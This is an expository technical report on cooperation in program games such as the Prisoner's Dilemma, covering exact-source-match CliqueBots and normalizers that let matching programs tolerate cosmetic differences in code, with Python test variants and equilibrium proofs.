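# Normal forms of source code as a way for matching programs to tolerate cosmetic differences

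## Cooperation by exact source match and the four types of code variation

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the opponent's source code and then chooses an action for its player. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly because programs that can read each other can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts that nobody will.

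The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the opponent's source code exactly matches its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, but if one copy has an extra space, both defect, even if the space has no meaning in the programming language. A natural fix is to convert both sources to a normal form before comparing them. A normal form is a standard text without the differences that should not count, such as spacing or variable names. An algorithm that does this conversion is called a normalizer, and it can be anything from a few lines that delete blanks to a full compiler. Normalizers differ in how many variants of a program they convert to the same form, and in whether they ever give the same form to two programs that behave differently.

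### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a program game

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating against a defector. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that T > R > P > S. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), in which language models wrote Python programs that read each other's code, uses the traditional values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Those values give the following table, with player 1's payoff first.

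| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can do better by switching alone.

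In the program version of the game, players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and the payoffs stay the same. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma checks "IF P1 = P2", where P1 and P2 are the texts of the two submitted programs. It cooperates if they match and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself.

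Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, both comparisons succeed, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

CliqueBot also never receives the sucker's payoff, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. Nor does CliqueBot need to understand the opponent's code. Comparing the two texts is quick and always finishes, even if the opponent is ten thousand lines of obscure arithmetic.

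There are many other equilibria, however. Duclaux and colleagues point out that two programs that defect unconditionally are also in equilibrium. A bigger problem is that each wording of CliqueBot creates its own cooperative equilibrium. If both players submit wording A, or both submit wording B, each gets 3. If one submits A and the other B, each gets 1, and either would have done better by submitting the other's file. The theory doesn't determine which file they should pick.

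Tennenholtz named the idea and developed its general theory, but others had described the program earlier. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits R. P. McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book, and then Tennenholtz. Howard learned of McAfee's unpublished article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", just before his own 1988 paper went to the printer, in time to add a closing note.

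### Howard's tournament and the extra spaces

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, arrived at self-recognition by imagining a tournament. A few years earlier, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had run tournaments in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with a record of each opponent's past moves. Howard wanted to model a single game, which has no such history. In Howard's tournament the players are anonymous, but each program receives its opponent's source code as data. Several copies of each program enter, and every player meets every other player exactly once.

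Howard considers the obvious entry, a program that simulates its opponent and responds to the result, but notes that if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. Comparing texts avoids this regress. Howard's program, MIRROR, plays C when the opponent's program is identical to itself and D otherwise, which is the same strategy later called CliqueBot.

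Howard's payoffs differ slightly from the traditional ones: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Suppose five unconditional defectors and five MIRRORs enter, so each player has nine games. A defector gets 1 point in each, since nobody cooperates with it, and finishes with 9. A MIRROR gets 2 points against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

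Howard raises an objection to the proposal in the same paper. The appendix prints a self-recognizing program of 37 lines in BASIC. If someone copies it, inserts extra spaces in one line, and changes the program's stored copy of that line to match, the result is a second self-recognizing program. The tournament then contains two types of player that differ by a few spaces, and each cooperates with its own copies but defects against the other. Howard calls this situation "scarcely unknown in the real world".

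Howard gives no figures for the points lost to layout differences, but they follow from the rules. Every player gets at least 1 point from each of its nine games, and a self-recognizer gets one more for each opponent with exactly its own text. A self-recognizer in a group of k identical texts therefore earns 9 + (k − 1) points. With all five in one group, each earns the original 13. If three of the five use one layout and two use another, the three earn 11 each and the two earn 10 each, and only four of the ten possible pairs cooperate. If all five layouts differ, no pairs cooperate and each self-recognizer earns 9, the same as the defectors, so the results alone would not distinguish the two kinds of player. The traditional payoffs produce the same pattern with larger gaps. Each self-recognizer earns 17 in the group of five, 13 in a group of three, 11 in a group of two, and 9 if no other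 player shares its layout.

No player gets less than 9, though. When two CliqueBots fail to match, both defect, so a mistaken mismatch loses only the gains from cooperation. Exact matching makes only this kind of mistake, while any looser comparison also risks cooperating with a program that defects. Howard recognized that the difficulty is to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation by them.

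The splits also bear on Howard's claim that a population of MIRRORs is stable. The argument, borrowed from evolutionary biology, is that a small group of invaders would score badly and die out after a few generations. That is true, but harmless invaders would die out too. If two players with extra spaces join a population of 100 MIRRORs, again with Howard's payoffs, each MIRROR earns 200 points (99 games at 2, two at 1) and each newcomer earns 102 (one game at 2, 100 at 1). Two unconditional defectors would instead earn 101 each. Selection therefore penalizes a program that differs by a space almost as heavily as one that always defects.

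The same problem arises in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz also proved that, in any finite game, program equilibria can produce every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure against the others' worst punishment. In the proof, all n players submit the same program, which compares each player's file with its own and, if one differs, plays the action that hurts that player most. If one player's file contained a stray space, the other programs would punish that player. That player's own program would find that every other file differed from its own, and would punish one of the other players.

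Later writers have repeated the objection with larger differences than Howard's blanks. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, repeat the point about spaces and generalize it. Many source texts can define the same program, but CliqueBot requires the same text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of a slightly different CliqueBot by someone "perhaps from a different community". Barasz and colleagues consider two CliqueBots that encode programs as numbers in different ways, and foresee a war between incompatible cliques. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds the example of a functionally identical program in another programming language. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, makes the broadest claim, that any behaviorally equivalent rewrite defeats this kind of cooperation.

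These are all cosmetic variants, programs whose text differs from another's but which choose the same action against every opponent. One line of code can remove differences in blanks, but recognizing a translation into another language may take a great deal of analysis. No algorithm can recognize every behaviorally equivalent rewrite, because van der Hoek and colleagues note that deciding whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of programs.

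In response, most later work stopped comparing texts. Barasz and colleagues build programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that run the opponent's code and stop the regress by cooperating outright with some small probability. A more modest fix is to give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues mention this option but dislike it, because somebody has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list, and each of them must cooperate in return. The economist Mikio Nakayama generalized Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing program" that accepts similar programs as well as copies. Normal forms belong with these last two approaches. They keep the text comparison, which is fast and always finishes, but replace the list with a rule.

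### Four types of code clone

Software engineering already has a scale for the kinds of variation a matching rule might need to tolerate. Programmers copy code, paste it elsewhere and adjust it, which causes trouble later because a bug in one copy is probably in the others too. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) cites studies in which duplicated code made up about 5% to 20% of a software system. Pieces of code that resemble each other in this way are called code clones, and the survey sorts them into four types.

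- **Type 1:** identical code except for whitespace, layout and comments.
- **Type 2:** code with identical syntactic structure, but possibly with different identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on), literals (values written out in the code, such as `5` or `"C"`) and types, in addition to the differences of type 1.
- **Type 3:** copied code with further edits. Statements may have changed, appeared or disappeared, in addition to the differences of type 2.
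- **Type 4:** code that performs the same computation by different syntactic means. The survey's example is a loop that computes a factorial and a recursive function that computes it too.

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) still uses the same four types almost unchanged. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) describes types 1 and 2 as well defined but types 3 and 4 as fuzzy, because researchers disagree about how much editing a type 3 clone may undergo and how similar in function two type 4 clones must be.

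For program games the scale has a more serious drawback. It is meant for finding copied code, including copies that no longer do what the original did, so types 2 and 3 allow changes of behavior. In Roy and Cordy's example of type 2, the line `d = d + 1` becomes `x = x + 5`. The new names are harmless, but the new number makes the code compute something else. The names also need not change consistently. The survey counts a fragment that tests `a > b` and then increases `b` as a type 2 clone of one that tests `i > j` and then increases `i`, although the first raises the smaller number and the second raises the larger. Its example of type 3 is a pair of methods from the Java library, one of which returns −1 where the other returns −0. Svajlenko and Roy state that some clones of types 2 and 3 share no semantics.

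All of this is acceptable in a tool for maintaining software, because a maintainer checks each reported pair and a wrong report wastes only a minute. CliqueBot acts directly on the result, so a wrong match may make it lose the game. Clone detectors also commonly ignore fragments shorter than 6 to 15 lines, because short resemblances are often accidental, but a whole entry in a program game may be no longer than that.

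The clone type of a variant indicates how far its text differs from the original, but a separate check is needed to establish whether its behavior also differs. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* does something similar by applying edits that preserve behavior, such as consistently renaming a local variable, to pairs of clones and testing whether detectors then classify the pairs differently.

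### A test set of seven programs

One program and six variants of it are enough to try out a normalizer at each level of the scale. The original, BASE, is a CliqueBot in Python that compares normal forms:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    # cooperate only with a match
    if norm(theirs) == norm(mine):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

The tournament calls `play` with two strings, the opponent's source code and the program's own, so BASE does not need to store a copy of itself. The tournament also supplies `norm`, the normalizer under test, which takes a program text and returns another string. Its code is the same for all entries and is not part of any of them. If `norm` returns its input unchanged, BASE is the plain CliqueBot that compares raw texts.

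V1 changes the layout and the comment. It indents by two spaces instead of four, moves some blanks, adds an empty line and rewords the comment.

```python
def play( theirs, mine ):
  if norm(theirs)==norm(mine):  # same program?
    return "C"

  else:
    return "D"
```

V2 keeps BASE's layout and renames the two parameters.

```python
def play(a, b):
    # cooperate only with a match
    if norm(a) == norm(b):
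        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

V2-SWAP keeps the names and exchanges the two literals, so that it defects against a match and cooperates with everyone else.

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    # cooperate only with a match
    if norm(theirs) == norm(mine):
        return "D"
    else:
        return "C"
```

The comment is now false, which is of no consequence to Python. V3 adds an assignment to a variable that nothing uses.

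```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    # cooperate only with a match
    spare = 0
    if norm(theirs) == norm(mine):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

V4 negates the condition and exchanges the branches, and the two changes cancel out.

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    # cooperate only with a match
    if not (norm(theirs) == norm(mine)):
        return "D"
    else:
        return "C"
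```

V5 compares the two normal forms character by character in a loop, after checking that they have the same length.

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    # cooperate only with a match
    x, y = norm(theirs), norm(mine)
    if len(x) != len(y):
        return "D"
    for i in range(len(x)):
        if x[i] != y[i]:
            return "D"
    return "C"
```

V1 is a type 1 clone of BASE, V2 and V2-SWAP are type 2, V3 is type 3 and V5 is type 4. V4 could be classed as type 3 because three lines are edited, or as type 4 because it expresses the same decision in another syntactic form. Svajlenko and Roy admit that the two types are hard to separate.

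These programs compare their opponents with themselves, which slightly complicates the question of whether the variants behave like BASE. Glass calls two strategies behaviorally equivalent if they make the same decision toward every player in the pool and every player makes the same decision toward them. On raw texts, BASE and V1 fail this test, because BASE plays C against BASE and V1 plays D. V1's extra blanks don't affect what the code does with its inputs, but they change one of those inputs, the program's own text. If `mine` is treated as an input like any other, two programs in the test set behave alike when they return the same letter for every pair of texts. By that standard, V1 through V5 all behave like BASE. Once a normalizer gives one of them the same normal form as BASE, the two also choose the same action against every opponent, so it is a cosmetic variant in the full sense.

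The table gives the payoffs when each variant meets BASE, with BASE's payoff first. One column is for comparing raw texts, and the other is for comparing normal forms with a normalizer that gives the variant and BASE the same one.

| Variant | Change | Clone type | Behaves like BASE | Raw texts | Same normal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | layout and comment | 1 | yes | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| V2 | parameter names | 2 | yes | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
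| V2-SWAP | "C" and "D" exchanged | 2 | no | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| V3 | unused assignment | 3 | yes | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| V4 | negated condition, exchanged branches | 3 or 4 | yes | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| V5 | comparison in a loop | 4 | yes | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

V2-SWAP tests for normalizers that remove too many differences. On raw texts, V2-SWAP cooperates with BASE, as it does with any program whose text doesn't match its own, while BASE defects. If a normalizer merges the two, both programs find a match, so BASE cooperates and V2-SWAP defects. Even an ordinary normalizer can do this. Svajlenko and Roy's example of type 2 detection replaces every identifier with one common token and every literal with another, which turns `"C"` and `"D"` into the same token and the two programs into the same text. A player who expects to meet BASE then gets 5 by submitting V2-SWAP and only 3 by submitting BASE, so two copies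 of BASE are no longer in equilibrium.

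## Comparing normal forms instead of raw text

A useful normalizer merges many programs, but only programs that behave alike. A few definitions make this requirement exact.

### Equivalence relations, soundness and completeness

An equivalence relation on texts has three properties: every text is equivalent to itself; if x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x; and if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z. It divides all texts into classes that don't overlap. For example, "differs at most in its comments" is an equivalence relation on Python programs. "Differs by at most one character" fails the third property, because two one-character changes in a row can produce a text that differs from the original by two characters.

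Every normalizer N defines an equivalence relation, in which x and y are equivalent if N(x) = N(y). A program's equivalence class is the set of all programs with the same normal form. Some ways of recognizing opponents don't define an equivalence relation. Howard points out that a small change to the self-recognizing program would produce two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognizes itself. Comparing normal forms can't produce this behavior, because P has the same normal form as itself and so would always recognize itself.

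A normalizer is sound if programs with the same normal form always behave alike, and complete if programs that behave alike always have the same normal form. As in the test set, two programs behave alike if they return the same letter for every pair of texts `theirs` and `mine`.

A normalizer that returns every text unchanged is sound but matches only identical texts. One that returns an empty text for every program is complete but unsound, and a CliqueBot that used it would cooperate with every program. No normalizer can be both sound and complete, because comparing its outputs would settle whether any two programs behave alike, which no algorithm can do in general. *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* (Levine and Szentes, 2006) proves this for Turing machines. Designers have good reason to insist on soundness and accept some incompleteness, because only a wrong match can make a CliqueBot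 cooperate with a defector.

Blass and Gurevich (1984), in *Equivalence Relations, Invariants, and Normal Forms*, distinguish invariants from normal forms. An invariant is any function that gives two texts the same value exactly when they are equivalent. A normal form, in their strict sense, is an invariant whose value is itself equivalent to the original text. Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, give the example of sorting two lists and comparing the results to find out whether they contain the same numbers. The sorted list is a normal form in the strict sense because it contains the same numbers as the original list.

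CliqueBot only compares outputs, so an invariant is enough for it. The rest of the discussion uses "normal form" for both kinds. The strict kind has the practical advantage that normalizers can run one after another. If the first turns each program into another program that behaves the same way, and the second is sound, then the combination is sound too. For example, one could delete comments, then rename variables, and check each step separately.

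### Finding a normal form by search

If an algorithm can decide whether two texts are equivalent, another algorithm can compute normal forms. In a simple construction by Blass and Gurevich, the second algorithm orders all possible texts by length, and alphabetically within each length. To normalize x, it tests each text in order for equivalence with x and returns the first that passes. The search ends at x or earlier, because x is equivalent to itself. Two equivalent texts belong to the same class, so the search returns the same first member for both.

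This settles what is possible in principle, but nobody could run the search on a real program. Under the relation that ignores layout and comments, even the most compact layout of BASE has about 80 characters. With 96 possible characters (the printable ASCII characters and the line break), more than 10¹⁵⁰ shorter texts come before it on the list.

A practical normalizer has to build the normal form directly from the text, using a method suited to the particular relation. A fast test for equivalence doesn't always provide such a method. Blass and Gurevich proved that no general method can turn a fast test into a fast invariant if the method uses the test only as a black box, feeding it pairs of texts and reading the answers. They also proved that no general black-box method can turn a fast invariant into a fast normal form in the strict sense.

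Fortnow and Grochow add evidence from arithmetic that the second gap is real. They treat two numbers as equivalent if their squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. This remainder is an invariant that takes one multiplication and one division to compute. But a fast way to compute a normal form for this relation would give a fast randomized method for factoring n.

The case n = 15 shows why. The numbers 2, 7, 8 and 13 are equivalent because their squares all leave the remainder 4 when divided by 15. Suppose their normal form is 2. Subtracting 2 from 7 gives 5, which is a factor of 15. Subtracting 2 from 8 gives 6, which shares the factor 3 with 15. Starting from 2 or 13 gives no useful factor, so a random choice among the four reveals one half the time. A matching program can avoid this difficulty because it only needs to compare the remainders.

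### When normalizing CliqueBots are in equilibrium

Let K be a normalizing CliqueBot with normalizer N. K cooperates if N(theirs) = N(mine) and otherwise defects. BASE is such a program. The following condition is derived here from the definitions and is not a published theorem. It assumes the usual payoff order T > R > P > S and that every program returns C or D against every opponent, a property that Duclaux and colleagues call mutually halting.

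The condition is that **(K, K) is a program equilibrium exactly when every program in K's class cooperates with K.**

The proof starts with two copies of K. They have the same normal form, so both cooperate and each player gets R. Now suppose one player switches to another program X while the other keeps K.

- If X is outside K's class, K defects. The player who switched gets P if X defects and S if X cooperates, so at most P, which is less than R.
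- If X is in K's class and cooperates with K, both programs cooperate. The player who switched gets R, the same as before.
- If X is in K's class and defects against K, K still cooperates. The player who switched gets T, which is more than R.

Each player can gain by switching if and only if the class contains a program that defects.

Soundness is enough to meet the condition. If N is sound, every program X in K's class returns the same letter as K for every pair of texts. K returns C whenever the two texts have the same normal form, so X returns C when it receives K's text and its own.

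An unsound normalizer can also meet the condition. Suppose a faulty normalizer's only mistake is to merge BASE with a program whose two branches both return `"C"`. That program cooperates with everyone, including BASE, so two copies of BASE are still in equilibrium. But two different members of the class may not be. If one player submits BASE and the other submits the unconditional cooperator, each gets 3 with the traditional payoffs, and the player with BASE could get 5 by switching to a program that always defects.

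Cooperation with K is therefore not enough for two different members to be in equilibrium. Let X and Y be any two programs that cooperate with each other, so that each player gets R. The only higher payoff is T, which a player can get only by defecting against a program that cooperates. X and Y are therefore in equilibrium exactly when neither cooperates with any program that defects against it. This condition holds if X and Y cooperate only with members of the class and every member cooperates with them.

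A sound normalizer guarantees that every member of the class returns the same letters as K, so each member cooperates with opponents in the class and defects against all others. Any two members are then in equilibrium. In Howard's tournament, a sound normalizer that ignored layout would put self-recognizers with different layouts back into one group.

Howard compares self-recognition to the "green-beard effect" from evolutionary biology. A green-beard gene would give its carriers a conspicuous label and make them altruistic toward anyone with that label. Mutants with the label but without the altruism could exploit the others. Howard's program avoids this because its label is its entire text. A normalizing CliqueBot is less protected because its label is only its normal form. V2-SWAP is this kind of mutant if the normalizer replaces all literals with the same token.

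Howard also suggests a looser rule: programs compare only the subroutines they use to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and may differ in everything else. The subroutine is then effectively a normal form. The rule is safe only if each program actually uses the subroutine that its opponent examines.

Duclaux and colleagues study games in which programs receive only partial information about each other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program the player might submit and any information it might receive, some other program looks the same to the opponent but plays whichever action the player prefers. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria without randomization have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection, so comparing normal forms cannot support cooperation in these equilibria if every normal form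 is shared by some program that defects.

If programs in the style of the test set could see only normal forms with every literal replaced by the same token, no opponent could reward cooperation. Exchanging `"C"` and `"D"` in a program's return statements would reverse its action without changing its normal form.

### Nakayama's kinship-recognizing program

The kinship-recognizing program in Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000) is closely related to the normalizing CliqueBot. Nakayama numbers every program and gives each one its opponent's number as input, but not its own. Ideally, a program would recognize every opponent that computes the same function as itself, but no algorithm can do that, so Nakayama defines a narrower relation.

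The construction starts with a finite set of redundant instructions, which have no effect on the rest of a program, so appending any number of them to the end leaves the program's function unchanged. With two such instructions, there are two ways to append one, four ways to append two, and the number of ways doubles with each added instruction. Removing all the redundant instructions from the end leaves a single program, called the ancestor. Two programs are kin if they have the same ancestor. An algorithm can check this in a finite number of steps.

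The ancestor is a normal form in Blass and Gurevich's strict sense, and it has the lowest number in its class. The relation is narrow, though. V3 differs from BASE by one unused assignment, but a rule of this kind would not merge them because the assignment comes before the other statements instead of at the end.

Nakayama defines a kinship-recognizing player as a program that cooperates with its kin and defects against every other program. If the set of redundant instructions is empty, each program is kin only to itself, and the player is an ordinary CliqueBot.

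The program x has to compare each opponent's number with its own, which it doesn't receive as input, so its existence needs proof. Nakayama's proof uses the second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. For every computable function f of two numbers, the theorem guarantees a program e that returns f(e, y) for every input y. In effect, a programmer can write a program as though it had access to its own number. Let f(x, y) be "cooperate" if x and y are kin and "defect" if they are not. This function is computable because kinship is decidable. The theorem therefore gives a program x that plays f(x, y) against every y, as the definition requires.

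*Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later paper by Nakayama, shows that the same proof works for any decidable relation, although cooperation may then be one-sided. For kinship, the paper proves that all kin of a recognizer are also recognizers, and that any two of these kin are in equilibrium because outsiders get at most 1 against them and kin get 3 against each other.

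These results depend on soundness. The paper derives the first result from kinship being an equivalence relation, but the argument also needs kin to compute the same function. For example, the relation that ignores literals is also an equivalence relation, but it puts V2-SWAP in the same class as BASE.

Nakayama shows that every kinship recognizer x has a "self-sacrificing" counterpart z, a program that computes the same function as x but is not its kin. Such a program must exist because an algorithm can recognize x's kin, but no algorithm can recognize all programs that compute the same function as x. Like x, z cooperates with all of x's kin, but they defect against z because they don't recognize it as kin. With Nakayama's payoffs, z gets 0 and its opponent gets 4. The program z defects against a copy of itself.

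This happens because the function z computes has x's number built in, so z compares its opponents with x instead of with itself. The programs in the test set receive their own text as `mine`, which prevents this. If a normalizer fails to match V5 with BASE, both programs defect and each gets 1.

Nakayama also proves that no program that always returns an answer can cooperate with the kinship recognizers in every family and nobody else, because no algorithm can decide which programs are kinship recognizers. Nakayama bases this on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide whether the function a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

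That step has a gap. The self-sacrificing program z computes the same function as x but is not a kinship recognizer, so being a recognizer does not depend on the function alone. The conclusion is still correct, and the following argument, also this report's own, repairs the proof. For any program p, one can write a program that first runs p for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, then gives the wrong answer if p has finished and the right answer otherwise. This program always returns an action, and it is a true recognizer only if p never finishes. An algorithm that could identify recognizers could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which is impossible.

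No sound normalizer is maximal in the variants it absorbs, although Nakayama's later paper calls the kinship recognizer "one of logically maximal" extensions of self-recognition. A sound normalizer N can't be complete, so there are two programs A and B that behave alike but have different normal forms. A new normalizer that returns N(B) whenever N would return N(A), and otherwise returns the same result as N, merges these two classes and is still sound. Designers therefore have no natural stopping point to agree on.

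### Agreeing on a normalizer

The tournament in the test set supplies `norm` to every entry, which hides a practical problem. Without that service, each entry has to include its own normalizer, and the normalizer's code becomes part of the text that the opponent compares. Suppose that one designer writes this function to delete empty lines, which is harmless in most Python programs:

```python
def norm(text):
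    return "\n".join(s for s in text.split("\n") if s.strip())
```

Another designer writes a longer version:

```python
def norm(text):
    kept = []
    for s in text.split("\n"):
        if s.strip():
            kept.append(s)
    return "\n".join(kept)
```

The two functions return the same result for every text, so if each designer adds one of them to BASE, the two entries tolerate exactly the same variants. They still defect against each other, because deleting empty lines doesn't turn one function into the other. The entries would match only if both used a normalizer strong enough to reduce the two versions of its own code to the same form.

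Normalizers of different strength cause a problem that better analysis of the code can't fix. Suppose one CliqueBot ignores empty lines and another ignores empty lines and comments. Given two texts that differ only in a comment, the first returns D and the second returns C. They behave differently, so every sound normalizer must give them different normal forms. If both normalizers are sound, the CliqueBots defect against each other. The same argument applies to any two normalizers that divide texts into different classes.

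To compare normal forms, the players must agree on a normalizer rather than on a whole file, as exact matching required. This is usually easier, because a tournament organizer can publish one normalizer and let the players write everything else as they like. Similarly, Nakayama's construction assumes that all programs share one numbering and one set of redundant instructions. The two CliqueBots in Barasz and colleagues' example defect because they encode programs as numbers in different ways.

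### Lists of accepted programs

Instead of a normalizer, CliqueBot could carry the list of acceptable texts that Barasz and colleagues mention, or a schema that describes them. The equilibrium proof above works for this program too, because it assumes only that K is one of the accepted programs. Two copies of a CliqueBot that accepts itself are in equilibrium exactly when every program it accepts cooperates with it.

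Lists of accepted opponents are more flexible than normal forms. Howard's P and Q, which recognize each other but not themselves, are in effect two programs whose lists each contain only the other. A list can also include programs that are written in other languages or use other normalizers.

Howard also describes a one-sided case. A "superior" program on a fast computer predicts what each "inferior" program will do and plays the same action. An inferior program can store the superior program's complete listing as data and cooperate if its opponent matches it. The superior program does not need to store any listings because it relies on its prediction.

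Mutual acceptance is harder to arrange. Programs A and B cannot each contain the other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other, so they need a more indirect way to refer to each other. A reformatted program also no longer matches its entry on other programs' lists of raw texts. Correcting the entry changes the text of the program that contains the list, and that program may then stop matching its own entry elsewhere. Storing normal forms would avoid this problem for cosmetic differences that the normalizer removes.

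Barasz and colleagues call cooperation by list brittle and opaque, and find it inelegant that all the reasoning about whom to trust happens outside the program. These objections also apply to normalizers, but less strongly. Someone must check each program on a list, while one soundness proof covers every program the normalizer will ever merge.

However, the reasoning still happens outside the program. A normalizing CliqueBot doesn't check whether an unfamiliar opponent would cooperate. FairBot, a proof-searching program by Barasz and colleagues, does, and two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. If a normalizing CliqueBot's class doesn't include FairBot, the CliqueBot defects against FairBot, so FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

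## Whitespace, comments and the spelling of tokens

The weakest normalizer worth publishing for a tournament removes only layout and comments, the only differences allowed between type 1 clones. It works on tokens, the smallest meaningful units of source code, such as names, numbers, strings, operators and brackets.

### From characters to tokens

For Python, the normalizer takes four steps:

1. Decode the bytes of the file into characters.
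2. Split the characters into tokens. Python's own tokenizer also produces a token at the end of each statement, and one wherever the indentation increases or decreases.
3. Drop the comments, the empty lines and the blanks between tokens.
4. Print the remaining tokens in a fixed layout, here with one blank between neighbors and one blank of indentation per level.

BASE then becomes:

```python
def play ( theirs , mine ) :
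 if norm ( theirs ) == norm ( mine ) :
  return "C"
 else :
  return "D"
```

V1 becomes the same text. Its two-space indentation produces the same indentation tokens as BASE's four spaces, and the third step removes its comment, empty line and extra blanks. BASE and V1 therefore cooperate.

V2 still doesn't match BASE, so the two continue to defect against each other. Its parameter names are tokens, which normalization keeps, and its normal form begins with `def play ( a , b ) :`. V3, V4 and V5 don't match BASE either. Neither does V2-SWAP, but in its case that is the right result.

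Comparing tokens also works better than comparing lines. Roy and Cordy show an `if` statement in a C-like language and a copy in which the braces are on their own lines. A line-by-line comparison can miss this copy even after removing all blanks and comments, although the tokens are the same. The same thing happens in Python when a programmer spreads an argument list over several lines.

Some clone detectors keep comments. *Scenario-Based Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques* (Roy and Cordy, 2008) describes a method by Marcus and Maletic that compares only comments and identifiers. This can help a maintainer find code about the same subject, but the method would merge BASE and V2-SWAP because they have the same comment and identifiers.

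### Where simple stripping is unsound

Deleting every blank and line break is easier than finding tokens, but in Python the indentation determines which statements belong to an `if`. This program is a CliqueBot:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    move = "C"
    if norm(theirs) != norm(mine):
        print("no match")
        move = "D"
    return move
```

If a player moves the line `move = "D"` four spaces to the left, it no longer belongs to the `if`, and the program always defects. Deleting all blanks makes the altered file identical to the original, so the CliqueBot cooperates with the defector and gets 0.

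Blanks inside strings matter too. The short function in the previous section that deletes empty lines would also delete an empty line in the middle of a long string. A comment remover that cuts each line at the first `#` is worse, because it can make a program that cooperates identical to one that defects. The statement `return "#C"[1]` returns the second character of its string and so cooperates, while `return "#D"[1]` defects. The remover reduces both to `return "`.

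JavaScript has braces, so its indentation is harmless, but its line breaks are not always harmless. The language inserts some missing semicolons automatically, including one after a `return` at the end of a line:

```javascript
return
  "C";
```

This code returns nothing, whereas `return "C";` on one line returns "C". In a tournament that counts any answer other than "C" as defection, the line break changes the program's move from cooperation to defection.

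Some comments also affect what a program does. In Go, a comment that starts with `//go:build` can exclude a whole file from compilation, and in Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, even an ordinary comment can change the compiled output. Python looks for an encoding declaration in the first two lines of a file, which tells it how to turn bytes into characters. Suppose a player saves the following file in UTF-8, Python's default encoding:

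```python
# coding: latin-1
def play(theirs, mine):
    if len("é") == 1 and norm(theirs) == norm(mine):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

UTF-8 stores "é" as two bytes. Without the encoding declaration on the first line, Python reads them as one character, and the program is a CliqueBot. With the declaration, Python reads them as two characters, so the length is 2 and the program always defects. A normalizer that decodes every file as UTF-8 and then drops comments gives both files the same normal form. A player who expects to meet the version without the declaration can submit the version with it and get 5.

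Docstrings look like comments but are data. A docstring is a string at the start of a function that describes what the function does. Python keeps it while the program runs, and the program can read it:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    "C"
    return play.__doc__
```

This program always cooperates, but it would always defect if its docstring were `"D"`, so a normalizer that drops docstrings is unsound. The four-step normalizer keeps them because a docstring is an ordinary string token.

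### Different spellings of the same token

Python treats `'C'`, `"C"` and `"\x43"` as the same string, and `0xAB` and `0XAB` as the same number. A normalizer can safely print each value in one standard spelling, because the running program receives only the value.

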